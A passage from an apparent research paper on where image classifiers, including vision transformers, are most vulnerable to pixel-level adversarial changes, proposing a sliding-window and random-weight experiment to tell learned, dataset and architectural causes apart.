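These comparisons also provide no evidence about patch borders, because none of them scores pixels by their position within a patch. There is good reason to expect a pattern, since a transformer's first layer applies the same weights to every patch, and so treats pixels at the same position in different patches alike. To test for one, one can average a vulnerability map over all the patches to get a single 16 by 16 map, then repeat this after shifting the image by a few pixels. Differences in vulnerability that keep their position within the patch after the shift come from the first layer. Repeating the neighbour test of Vargas and Su on pairs of pixels within a patch and pairs that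 straddle a border would show whether the borders also interrupt clumps of vulnerable pixels.

### Telling the causes apart

One experiment can separate most of these explanations for a particular classifier. The first step is to enlarge a photograph so that its shorter side is 320 pixels, slide a 224-pixel window across it, and compute a vulnerability map at each position. This moves the object by up to 96 pixels within the classifier's input without adding an artificial border or mask. The second step is to recompute the maps with random weights in every layer.

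| When the window slides, the vulnerable pixels | With random weights, the pattern | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| move with the object | disappears | what the classifier learned about the object |
| stay near the centre | disappears | the layout of the training images |
| stay near the centre | remains | the wiring, which favours central pixels |
| stay on a regular grid | remains | the wiring of the first layers |

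Changing only one possible cause of a spatial pattern gives the clearest evidence of what produced it. The module that Hwang and colleagues put in front of their classifiers moved the most sensitive pixels onto a grid while the photographs stayed the same, so the architecture must have produced the grid. Maps averaged over a dataset are much weaker evidence. The hot spots in PatchMap reflect both where objects tend to lie and the locations for which the patches were optimised. The near-identical maps of certified tolerances for MNIST may also be partly due to the black border around every digit.

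Even a pattern that follows the object shows only where the classifier is vulnerable, which may differ from what it relies on. Testing reliance requires changing the content in ordinary ways, such as giving an object a different background. A classifier can be vulnerable in regions it does not rely on, and the reverse is also possible. When Karjauv covered the ball in ImageNet's basketball photographs, at least one background cell still predicted "basketball" in 96% to 98% of images for Swin and MaxViT, probably because of the players and the court. A classifier that uses such a large area may depend heavily on the background, yet a one-pixel map could be blank there because no single pixel matters enough.
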